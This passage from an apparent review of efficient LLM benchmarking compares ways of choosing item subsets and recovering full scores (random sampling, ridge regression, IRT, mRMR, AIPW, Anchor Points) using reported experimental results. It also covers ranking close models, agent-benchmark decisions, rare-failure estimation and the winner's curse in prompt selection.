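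Hsu and Shekhar expected FAQ-style selection to shorten their sequences, but on some of their synthetic datasets drawing all questions with equal probability did better than the adaptive rules. Part of the reason is that the gambler must never end up in debt, so one very large correction limits every bet. With equal probabilities, the largest allowed bet against a score of 50% is 0.67. It falls to 0.05 if some questions have only a twentieth of that probability, as a 5% share of equal sampling permits. Evidence then accumulates much more slowly with each answer, and better-chosen questions may not make up for it.

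## Does choosing items carefully beat a random sample?

A random sample comes with a guarantee, but some of its items reveal little, such as questions that every model gets right. Coresets, adaptive selection and Fisher information are used to choose more informative items. Whether they succeed depends mostly on the target model. Researchers have found nearly opposite results for targets that resemble the source models and for targets that are stronger than all of them.

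### When new models resemble old ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, ran 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Six come from HELM Lite, five from GLUE and seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the last is ImageNet, a test of image classifiers. Each has item-level results for 83 to 448 models. For the test on similar models, they randomly chose three quarters of the models as sources, used the rest as targets, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the estimation gap in points, averaged over the 19 benchmarks.

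| How the method picks items | How it estimates the full score | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| At random | Ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Joint search for items and weights | Linear regression | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| At random | AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
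| Clustering | gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Clustering | p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Clustering | Anchor Points, predictor | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Lasso, a regression that drops most items | The same regression | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| At random | Filling in the matrix from a few patterns | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Clustering | Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The second row is surprising because its method picks items at random, just as the baseline does, and differs only in how it uses the results. A regression learns to predict a model's full score from its results on the 50 random items, with each source model providing one training example. The evaluator then applies the regression to the target model. With 83 models, the regression has about 62 examples for 50 inputs, so an ordinary regression would mostly fit noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to prevent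 this.

The first three rows separate the effect of the predictor from the effect of choosing items. Replacing the plain average with a regression lowers the gap by 1.9 points, and searching through 10,000 subsets for a good one lowers it by another 0.2. In Li and colleagues' results on MMLU, most of the improvement also came from the predictor and little from their trained policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of items matters relatively little.

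Part of the regression's gain requires no knowledge of the items. Suppose the source models' full scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points, and a score on a random sample of 50 items also has a standard error of 7 points. The best guess for the full score of a new model from the same pool is then halfway between its sample score and 50%. If it gets 60% on the sample, the estimate is 55%. This lowers the typical error from 7 points to about 5, because extreme sample results are often partly luck. The penalty in ridge regression pulls estimates towards the source models' average in much the same way.

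The weighted version of Anchor Points was the only method that did worse than the plain average with 50 items. Vivek and colleagues proposed that score for ranking models, so this result doesn't show that it fails at that task. The predictor version was meant for estimating accuracy, but its gap widened from 3.4 to 4.1 points when the subset grew from 100 to 200 items. Zhang and colleagues found that it performs poorly when the subset is large and the benchmark is small.

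### Is a clever method worth twice the data?

Zhang and colleagues also write that a random sample with twice as many items beats every other method, even when new models resemble old ones. Their own averages don't support this for similar models. A plain average of 100 random items has a gap of 3.3 points. Three methods have smaller gaps with 50 items (2.7, 2.9 and 3.0), and two more match it. The gap for 200 random items is 2.1, about the same as the 2.0 for the best method with 100.

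The statement clearly holds for stronger models, where 100 random items give a gap of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 items gives 4.0. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, does not include the comparison with twice the data.

A fairer summary for similar models is that 50 items chosen by the best methods are worth slightly more than 100 random ones. The advantage narrows as the subset grows, partly because several of the benchmarks are small. RTE, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, has only 277 items, so 200 of them are 72% of the benchmark and any sensible average is close to the full score. Random sampling would catch up more slowly on a benchmark with 10,000 items.

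### Choosing items by relevance and redundancy

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao take a different view of the value of selection. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, they treat the benchmark's items as possible inputs to a regression and choose among them with a standard method, *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR).

It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. An item's relevance is the mutual information between the source models' results on it and their full scores. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the subset. The first pick is the most relevant item, and each later pick is the item with the highest

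relevance / redundancy.

Suppose item A has a relevance of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.20, and item B has 0.24 and 0.08. The ratio of relevance to redundancy is 1.5 for A and 3 for B, so B joins the subset, although A by itself is more informative about the full score. Items that all source models get right, or all get wrong, have a relevance of zero, so items 1, 5 and 6 in the invented six-item benchmark at the start could never be chosen. On real benchmarks, mRMR chooses mainly questions of medium difficulty, whereas Anchor Points and gp-IRT choose questions across the whole range of difficulty.

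The recovery rule is kernel ridge regression, which uses the products of pairs of results as well as the individual results. When a model solves two particular items, the estimate can therefore rise by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao tested this using right-or-wrong results from 13 benchmarks, prepared by Zhang and colleagues. On the seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 30 source models and a tenth of the items, mRMR with kernel regression had a gap of 1.5 points. The gap was 1.9 points for the best of 10,000 random subsets with the same regression, and 2.8 points for the plain average of a random sample. Allowing for the size of the benchmarks, a random sample would need about 27% of the items to match mRMR.

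The choice of items matters here, but less than the regression does. The whole method has 1.3 points less error than a random sample with a plain average, but only about 0.3 points less than the lucky random subset. The test conditions also help the method, because Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao drew the source models evenly from ten bands of scores, so even a small pool covered the range of the targets. An evaluator who uses whatever past results exist can't control that coverage.

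The advantage also depends on the kind of scoring. On summarisation tasks with graded scores, mRMR did not consistently beat the search through 10,000 random subsets. For coding tasks, items were chosen from the models' results on a single attempt, then used to predict the share of problems that a model solves within *k* attempts. With 10% or 15% of the items, subsets from Anchor Points combined with a regression did best.

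### When there are few source models

mRMR also fails when there are only a few source models. With 15 of them, gp-IRT gave lower errors, which Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao attribute to its broad, representative choice of items.

A rough calculation shows why 15 models are too few. If the results on all 12,000 items of a benchmark were coin flips, unrelated to ability, about six items would still separate the seven best models from the other eight with at most one mistake, and they would look extremely relevant. With 30 models, the chance that even one item would separate the top half from the bottom half this well is less than one in a thousand. Real results are not coin flips, but with few models the selection picks up items that match the models' ranking by chance as well as informative ones.

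Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, tested ten selection methods on models that take or produce speech, a field with few models to learn from. They used 18 models and about 16,000 items from 40 tasks, with 12 models as sources and the other six as targets in each round. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the targets' estimated and full scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 200 items |
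|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Random sample, ridge regression | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Best of 1,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Item response theory | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Items on which the models' results vary most | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Anchor Points | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Clustering on text, sound and past results together | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

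The methods rank in almost the reverse of their order in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Clustering does best, and the regressions do worse than the plain average from 50 items on. Gan and colleagues suspect that the learned methods overfit to the 12 source models, which is consistent with what Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found with 15 such models.

The choice of measure probably also explains some of the reversal. A regression that pulls every estimate halfway towards the source average can greatly reduce the estimation gap, but it doesn't change the correlation, because stretching or squeezing all the estimates uniformly has no effect on correlation. Gan and colleagues' measure therefore doesn't reflect the part of the regression's gain that comes from this pull.

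The random baseline could also have been stronger. Gan and colleagues gave each task an equal chance of being picked at every draw, but did not fix the number of items per task. With 50 draws and 40 tasks, about 11 tasks get no item on average, although every task counts equally in the full score. Drawing one random item from each task, plus ten more, would have covered every task with the same total of 50 items. Part of clustering's lead may come from covering more tasks.

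Even so, the lead at the smallest sizes is large, and it agrees with the original Anchor Points experiments, where clustering helped most with a handful of items. Anchor Points reaches 0.80 with ten items, against 0.56 for the random sample, but is slightly behind with 200. The combined clustering stays ahead throughout, but clustering on text alone or on sound alone did worse overall than random sampling across the range from 10 to 200 items. An evaluator with a new collection of tasks would have had little reason to expect the combination to work when its main components did not.

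### Fisher information against random items

Item response theory offers the most explicit criterion for choosing items, Fisher information. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a test in which this criterion performed poorly.

The data cover 12 models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. A neural network fits an item response model with four parameters per item, and the test keeps the 50 to 1,000 items with the most information. It then compares the models' ranking on these items with their ranking on all 29,309. One version of the selection treats each item's estimated difficulty as exact. The other, which is the paper's own proposal, averages the information over the plausible range of difficulties. The models are scored either by their average result or by their estimated ability.

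Random subsets had the higher rank correlation in 19 of the 20 comparisons with selected subsets of the same size. In the other, the selected subset had 0.862 and the random one 0.861. With 1,000 items and scoring by ability, the standard selection reached a Kendall correlation of 0.66, the averaged version 0.91 and random items 0.99.

The standard selection requires the evaluator to decide which ability to choose items for, because an item is informative only near its own difficulty. At the ability of the strongest of the 12 models, 88% of items give almost no information, and at that of the weakest, 70% do. A fixed subset that suits one end of the leaderboard is therefore nearly useless at the other. Adaptive tests choose items separately for each model, so this result does not count directly against them.

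Mandujano Reyes blames the reference ranking instead, which comes from the same fitted model that scores every subset, so almost any reasonable subset can reproduce it. This explains why random items do so well, but not why the chosen ones do worse. The reference ranking is also uncertain. Only two of the 66 pairs of models could be ordered with confidence, so a subset that swaps a few pairs may not be wrong about them. A comparison with an outside ranking, such as people's votes, would be more informative, but Mandujano Reyes leaves it for future work because the old scores for several of the models were no longer available.

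### More from past results, without choosing items

Another way to improve on the plain average is to use more of the information in the answers a model has already given. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PKPS that does this without selecting items. It describes each model by the wording of its answers and treats two models as similar if they answer similar questions in similar ways, even if they were never tested on the same question. A simple regression then predicts a model's score on a task from its position relative to the other models.

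PKPS is much more accurate than a plain average when there is very little data. On 18 HELM tasks with 93 models, the plain average is off by 29 points with one question per task, and PKPS is off by 14. With eight questions per task, the plain average is better, off by 9.2 points against 10.9 for PKPS. On a second collection, with 16 tasks and 45 models, PKPS is still ahead with eight questions, at 6.0 points against 8.1. Combining PKPS with other predictions beat the plain average on both collections, with either one or eight questions per task.

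The eight-question result on HELM shows again how quickly the model's own answers become a better guide to its score than predictions from other models. Predictions from similar models help when the sample is tiny, but their error never falls below a certain level, while the error of a random sample keeps shrinking as questions are added.

### When new models are stronger

So far the targets have come from the same pool as the sources. To test extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark, then used the bottom half as sources and the top 30% as targets. They again allowed 50 items per target, and repeated the test with 100 and 200.

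| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random sample, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |

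The two methods that did best on similar models are now almost three times as far off as a plain average. The other four, which the table leaves out, had gaps of 8.2 to 16.6 points with 50 items. More items hardly help the regressions. Going from 50 to 200 items cuts the error of ridge regression by less than a fifth, compared with more than half for the random sample.

This failure is predictable from the earlier example, where the guess was halfway between the sample average and the source models' average of 50%. If a new model's true score is 80%, its sample average will be near 80%, so the guess will be about 65%. Moving the guess toward 50% helped correct for lucky and unlucky samples among ordinary models, but it underestimates this exceptional model by about 15 points.

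A larger sample would weaken this pull, but it wouldn't solve a second problem with regression. If every source model failed an item, its result is the same in all the training examples, so the regression gives it a weight of zero and the new model gets no credit for solving it. A stronger model gains most on these items, as the fifth model in the invented benchmark gained from item 6. Selection by mRMR makes the problem worse because it never picks such items.

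The methods based on item response theory (IRT) do much better. IRT allows a new model to have a higher ability than any source model. But if no source model has solved an item, the data show only that it is hard, so its fitted difficulty depends on the prior and may be too high or too low for the new model. On average, gp-IRT is about as accurate as the plain average for stronger models with 50 items, and a little worse with 200. IRT kept these methods from collapsing, which counts in favour of Liao and colleagues' position, but it gave them no advantage over a random sample.

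Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao repeated the test with their own method on the seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 30 source models and a tenth of the items. The targets were always the top 30% of models. The figures are again estimation gaps in points, weighted toward benchmarks where scores vary less.

| Method | Similar models | Sources from the bottom 70% | Sources from the bottom 50% |
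|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel regression | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel regression | 1.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Random sample, AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The method that did best on similar models has more than three times the error of a random sample when the target models are stronger than the source models. With source models from the bottom half, it also puts about 24% of model pairs in the wrong order, against 12% for the random sample. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao acknowledge this and recommend their subsets for checkpoints in training and for experiments away from the frontier.

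The two studies, one critical of careful selection and the other in favour of it, therefore agree about stronger models. They disagree somewhat about Anchor Points, which was slightly worse than random sampling in Zhang and colleagues' test and much worse in this one. The disagreement could come from differences in the benchmarks, the subset sizes or the number of source models.

### Why AIPW survives

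AIPW, another name for the difference estimator, was the only method in either study that kept an advantage on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues, who added it to the comparison, fit a separate ridge regression for each target model on the 50 random items that the target has run. The regression predicts the target's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. AIPW then uses the predictions for every item in the benchmark to correct the plain average when the sample is easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark.

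AIPW's regression uses the same response matrix as the ordinary method's, but its training examples are items rather than source models. The ordinary regression has to extrapolate when the target is stronger than the source models. AIPW avoids this because the evaluator draws the 50 items at random from the benchmark, so the remaining items are of the same kind. Items that no source model solved will appear among the 50 in roughly the same proportion as in the full benchmark, and the target's results will show how often it solves them.

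The gain over a random sample depends on how well the source models predict the target's results. According to Zhang and colleagues, careful selection can reduce the variance by a fraction of up to ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*), where the target runs *n* of the *N* items and ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual results. If ρ is 0.5 and *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance can fall by about a quarter and the typical error by 13%.

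That is close to the measured result on stronger models. With 50 items, AIPW's gap was 12.6% smaller than the plain average's, and it was smaller on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. By the square-root rule, 50 items with AIPW are about as accurate as 65 with the plain average. On similar models the reduction was 30.4%, which raises the equivalent to about 103 items. With 200 items, the reductions were only 12.4% and 2.3%.

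Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found a smaller advantage. With sources from the bottom half, AIPW's gap was 2.89 points and the plain average's was 3.12, with overlapping 95% ranges. AIPW hardly ever does worse than a plain average, so it is a safe choice, but its gain at the frontier is modest. An evaluator who has no response matrix yet would probably get more accuracy by spending the money on extra random items.

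### Stronger, or merely different?

Zhang and colleagues explain the failures by *model similarity*, the extent to which the target succeeds and fails on the same items as the source models. Two models with scores of 70% will agree on 58% of items by chance, because both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Their measure is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

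similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 80% of items, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.52. A target's overall similarity is the average of its similarities to all the source models.

Scores near 90% are easier to estimate than scores near 50%, so Zhang and colleagues divide each model's error by the standard deviation of its results before comparing the result with similarity.

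With this adjustment, less similar targets had larger errors under almost every method. For a random subset with ridge regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The plain average showed no clear relation, as expected, since it ignores the source models. AIPW also showed the pattern, since its predictions are worse for unusual models. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than the plain average with 100, but the plain average did better for the least similar models.

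With a correlation of −0.2, similarity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the errors. Similarity clearly matters, but within a pool of ordinary models it is a poor predictor of the error in any one model's estimate.

The measure also can't distinguish a model with different strengths from one that is simply better. Suppose a source model scores 50% and a target scores 90%, solving everything the source solves. They agree as often as their scores allow, but that is only 60% of items. Chance agreement is 50%, so their similarity is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A much stronger model therefore always counts as dissimilar, even if the only difference is that it solves more items.

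An experiment by Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao helps to separate the two. They held out whole model families, such as Meta's Llama or IBM's Granite, so that the sources included no models from the target's family but still covered the full range of scores. Their method's gap stayed at about 1.5 points, while gp-IRT's rose from 1.8 to 2.1 and Anchor Points' from 3.4 to 4.2. These increases are small compared with the jump from 1.5 to 10.5 points for stronger targets.

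Predictions therefore seem to be far worse when a target model scores outside the range of the source models than when it comes from an unfamiliar developer. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results are consistent with this. When they used only source models below 80% accuracy, the regression still beat the random sample for targets similar to the sources, but its errors grew for better models outside that range. The evidence on families is thinner, because it covers only five families of open models from one leaderboard. A method that predicts Llama and Granite models well could still do poorly on a model trained in a very different way.

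A random subset also has the practical advantage of leaving the choice of recovery rule open. The evaluator can calculate a regression estimate, an AIPW estimate and a plain average from the same 50 answers. If the regression gives 65% and the plain average 80%, the difference is more than two standard errors, so the evaluator knows that the new model may be outside the regression's range. With a subset of medium-difficulty items chosen by mRMR, the plain average doesn't estimate the full score, so it can't serve as a check.

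### Experiments that could settle it

Most existing comparisons can't isolate the value of choosing items, because each method has its own selection and recovery rules. A better experiment would combine each selection rule (random with fixed quotas per task, clustering, mRMR, the best of 10,000 random subsets) with each recovery rule that can work with it, and run every combination on the same target models. It would also vary the number of source models from about ten to several hundred, since the ranking of methods seems to depend on it, and measure both the estimation gap and the order of the models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao come closest to this, applying regressions to the subsets from Anchor Points and gp-IRT.

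Such an experiment needs many target models because the differences it looks for are small. If the difference between two methods' errors varies by about 1.5 points from one model to the next, testing 100 independent models estimates the average difference only to within ±0.3 points, which is as large as mRMR's advantage over the best random subset. Models from the same family are not independent, so even more would be needed, and agent benchmarks rarely have results for that many.

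To test whether the estimates hold for stronger models, a team could fix its subset and recovery rule using only models released in one year, publish both, and then compare the estimates with full runs of the next year's models. Several studies have split models by release date, and their methods mostly did well. But many new entries on a leaderboard of open models are variants of older ones and no stronger than the best of them, so a split by date can end up testing only interpolation.

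Splitting by score has the opposite defect. Zhang and colleagues take sources from the bottom half and targets from the top 30%, which leaves out the models in between. A laboratory would normally have results for the previous best model. The milder split, with sources from the bottom 70%, lowered mRMR's gap from 10.5 to 7.6 points, and in a real release the new model might be closer still to the earlier ones. These experiments don't show how large the error would be for a new model three points better than the previous best.

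The year-to-year test should therefore record how far each new model scores above the best source model and report errors separately for each distance. It should also report whether each error is an overestimate or an underestimate, because an average of absolute errors doesn't show whether a method consistently underrates new flagship models. The benchmark must also leave room for higher scores. If last year's best model already solves 95% of the items, a new model can score at most five points higher, which makes the test too easy for the selection methods.

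Running ten new models on 1,000 tasks each would cost about $76,000 at $7.63 per task, the cost Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.1. The test would cost almost nothing where developers or leaderboards already publish item-level results for frontier models. A method that chooses items carefully would pass if, for models that score higher than the best source model, its errors were clearly smaller than those of a random sample of the same size and it did not consistently overestimate or underestimate their scores.

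## What must survive the cut: scores, rankings, subgroup results and decisions

The estimation gap measures how well a subset reproduces a score, but many people run benchmarks for other reasons, such as choosing between two models, finding a model's weaknesses, or checking whether it ever makes a certain kind of mistake. The methods in this dispute are also designed to produce different results. Wu and colleagues estimate one model's score on a fixed bank of questions, Vivek and colleagues proposed their weighted score only for ranking models, and Liao and colleagues estimate an ability. A subset can preserve one of these results but lose another. On GSM8K, for example, EffiEval ranked models better than a random sample did but estimated their scores less accurately.

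### Two close models

A subset's ranking of models can have a correlation above 0.9 with the full benchmark's ranking and still put the wrong model first. Suppose a leaderboard has 50 models, and a subset swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on to the bottom. This reverses only 25 of the 1,225 pairs, so the Kendall correlation is 0.96. Ling and colleagues warn that a subset can preserve an overall ranking and still reverse close models, and they recommend leaving a comparison unresolved when the items can't separate two models.

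Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict missing benchmark scores from known ones. Their predictions put two models in the right order for 83.8% of all pairs and for 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. These figures imply about 56% for pairs closer than five points, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 56% is only approximate because the reported figures are medians across benchmarks.

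Suppose two models have true scores of 72% and 70%, and each is tested on a subset of about 130 random items, which gives each score a standard error of four points. The table shows how much running both models on the same items helps, depending on how strongly their results correlate. It assumes the benchmark is much larger than the subset.

| Items | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better model leads | Items per model for a range of ± 2 points |
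|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random items | 5.7 points | 64% | 4,000 |
| Same items, correlation 0.5 | 4.0 points | 69% | 2,000 |
| Same items, correlation 0.8 | 2.5 points | 79% | 800 |

Sharing the items helps a lot, but 130 items are still too few. Even with the numbers in the last column, the 95% range would include zero in about half of all attempts.

With a correlation of 0.5, the two models disagree on only about 27 of the 130 items. The better model would typically answer 15 of these correctly and the other 12. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 70% of the time, so McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, would not detect a significant difference between the two being compared.

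### Choosing between agents with part of the tasks

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, measured how many tasks an evaluator needs to reach the same verdict on two agents as with the full benchmark. Huang took public records of completed runs, revealed the tasks in random orders, and checked the verdict after every additional 5%.

The evaluator first sets a threshold, such as preferring agent A only if it beats B by more than five points. Under the main rule, the evaluator then resamples the observed tasks many times. They reach a verdict only if at most 5% of the resamples fall on the other side of the threshold and the observed tasks cover every task group, such as each code repository, roughly in proportion to its size. Otherwise the comparison stays unresolved.

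A share of the tasks counts as sufficient if the rule gives the wrong verdict in at most 5% of cases in each direction, gives verdicts without the required coverage in at most 5% of cases, and leaves at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The table shows the smallest sufficient share at three thresholds.

| Benchmark | Pairs of agents | Tasks | 0 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
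| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 153 | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 6 | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | 300 | None up to 95% | 55% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78 | 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The main obstacle was unresolved comparisons rather than wrong verdicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep the error rates within their limits, but it left 94% of the comparisons unresolved. Reporting only the error rates would make this look like a success.

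The rule seems to need so many tasks on the SWE-bench benchmarks partly because it is cautious. When Huang relaxed the coverage requirement by one task per group, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough at the zero threshold. As Huang describes it, the resampling also does not account for how few tasks remain. If an evaluator has run 285 of 300 tasks, and A has won 35 of the 60 on which the agents disagree, about a tenth of the resamples would favour B. The comparison would stay unresolved, even though B would need a net gain of ten on the last 15 tasks to catch up.

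Running the cheapest tasks first can hide differences between agents. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as a full run but never covered the required domains. An evaluator who had to decide at that point would have missed four of the five cases in which one agent was more than five points better than another. The test involved only four agents, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

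### An 80-task version of a coding benchmark

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a subset for developers of agent harnesses. The full benchmark has 350 real software issues in eight programming languages, and the subset has 80, ten from each language.

Zheng and colleagues first ran seven harnesses with three models, 21 combinations in all, on all 350 tasks. Within each language, they sorted the tasks into four difficulty bands by how often these combinations solved them, and set quotas of two, three, three and two tasks. A search then repeatedly swapped a chosen task for another from the same band, looking for subsets that matched all 21 combinations' scores in each language. It penalised any subset that reversed two combinations more than five points apart on the full set, or shrank the gap between them to less than 2.5 points. They also rejected subsets whose average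 cost per task differed from the full benchmark's by more than about 10%.

The average score of the 21 combinations was 66.07% on the subset and 66.10% on the full benchmark. Those scores guided the search for the subset, so the close match mainly shows that the search worked. Six other combinations provide better evidence. Their subset scores were within 1.7 points of their full scores, and their ranking was the same. For comparison, a score on 80 randomly chosen tasks out of the 350 would have a standard error of about 4.5 points for a model that solves 70%. But each of the six shares either its harness or its model with the calibration runs, so the check doesn't cover an entirely new system.

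Running the short version costs 25.3% as much as running the full benchmark. It contains 23% of the tasks, so the saving comes from running fewer tasks rather than cheaper ones. Zheng and colleagues recommend the short version for quick checks during development and the full benchmark for final reports.

### Where a model is weak

A developer deciding what to improve needs a separate score for each ability, and shrinking a benchmark reduces precision most for abilities tested by few items. If 50 items test an ability and the subset keeps a tenth of them, the score for that ability depends on five answers and has a standard error of about 20 points.

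*Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shortened benchmarks still show a model's strengths and weaknesses. It used eight multilingual benchmarks with 40 to 42 models each, and an automatic tagger sorted the questions into as many as 35 capability groups. *Profile alignment* is the rank correlation between a model's group scores on the full benchmark and the estimates of those scores from the shortened one. *Weakness recovery* is the share of a model's three weakest groups that are also among its three lowest estimates. Random guessing would recover about 10%.

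DiagAnchor gives every group at least one item if the budget allows and distributes the rest in proportion to the square root of group size. A group of 400 items therefore gets about twice as many as a group of 100, instead of four times. Within each group, the method clusters the items by past models' results and runs those nearest the cluster centres.

The recovery rule predicts the target model's score on an unseen item from the source models' scores, giving more weight to source models that agree with the target on the items the target has run. It then corrects the prediction using a similar item the target has run, by adding the target's score on that item minus the source models' weighted average. If the target scores 1 and the average is 0.8, the correction is +0.2, so an unseen item with a source average of 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.7.

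The table shows results with 10% of the items. "Quotas only" uses DiagAnchor's allocation but draws the items at random within each group.

| Method | Rank correlation between models | Estimation gap | Profile alignment | Weakest groups recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.94 | 1.3 | Not defined | 41% |
| Quotas only | 0.93 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 57% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.96 | 1.3 | 0.71 | 63% |
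| TailoredBench | 0.94 | 1.7 | 0.71 | 63% |
| Anchor Points | 0.93 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor | 0.94 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 72% |

A random sample estimates scores and ranks models about as well as the best methods here, but it misses most of the weakest groups. DiagAnchor finds more of them than any other method, though its error in the overall score is somewhat larger. Its lead in finding the weakest groups shrank to 3.9 points with 5% of the items, and with 1% Anchor Points was slightly better. When the ten newest models were the targets and only older ones were sources, DiagAnchor led by 4.8 points with 10% of the items.

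With 5% of the items, Liu and colleagues recovered 70% of the weakest groups when they gave every group equal weight and 62% when they allocated items in proportion to group size. But equal weights produced a larger estimation gap, 2.2 points compared with 1.9, so the two aims conflict.

The gain is also small for groups that the quotas ignore. When Liu and colleagues regrouped the same items by language, DiagAnchor recovered 64.1% of the weakest languages with 10% of the items, compared with 63.0% for the best alternative. A team that needs to know which languages a model handles badly should therefore set quotas by language.

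The differences were not tested for statistical significance, and scores on the full benchmarks are also uncertain. One benchmark has 895 items in 28 groups, or about 32 per group. A score on 32 items estimates the wider ability with a standard error of about 8 points, so the three groups with the lowest scores on the full benchmark might not be the lowest on a fresh set of questions.

### Rare failures

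If a model fails once in a thousand tries, a random sample of 50 items will contain no failures about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). An evaluator needs about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After 50 correct answers in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 5.8%.

Choosing informative items makes rare failures harder to find, because most selection rules favour items on which past models differ, and those failures may lie among items that nearly every model gets right. A fixed benchmark of 1,000 items would contain about one such failure for this model, so the evaluator needs a larger pool.

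Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, make templates by replacing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems with blanks. Each template gives about 100,000 versions of a problem. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value would take about ten million uniformly drawn runs. But they found that failures cluster around particular values. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of those on another involved the number 35.

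Their procedure finds such clusters and then corrects for having looked there:

1. Draw versions of the problem with equal probability and record the failures.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that are common among the failures.
3. Draw again and repeat, ten times in all.
4. Mix in some uniform sampling, so that every version keeps a chance of selection.
5. Weight each failure by its ordinary probability divided by the probability actually used.

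The last step is inverse-probability weighting, which keeps the estimate unbiased even though the sample is full of failures.

Across three small models, the method usually cut the number of problems needed by more than half, and in the best case by a factor of 156. In that best case, the model's answer was a majority vote over 16 attempts. With votes over four attempts on the same template, there was almost no saving. Kim and colleagues count each majority vote as one run, so the number of model calls is much higher. They also report the best sample sizes after comparing many, whereas an evaluator would have to choose the sizes in advance. The method also gains little when failures are spread evenly.

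It did separate models that look identical on ordinary tests. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Developers often use a small subset to choose among many prompts, settings or checkpoints, then report the winner's score on the same items. That score is too high on average because choosing the top scorer favors candidates that got lucky on those items. This is called the *winner's curse*.

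Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If the prompts' results have a correlation of 0.5, the best score will average about 76%, an overestimate of about 6 points. With 1,600 items the overestimate would be only about 1.5 points, so shrinking the benchmark worsens this bias, known as the winner's curse.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. After the prompt search ends, they freeze the shortlist and randomly split a separate pool of items into two halves. They use one half to give each candidate a weight that rises with its score, and the other half to score the weighted mixture. They do this for ten random splits and average the results. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the weights.

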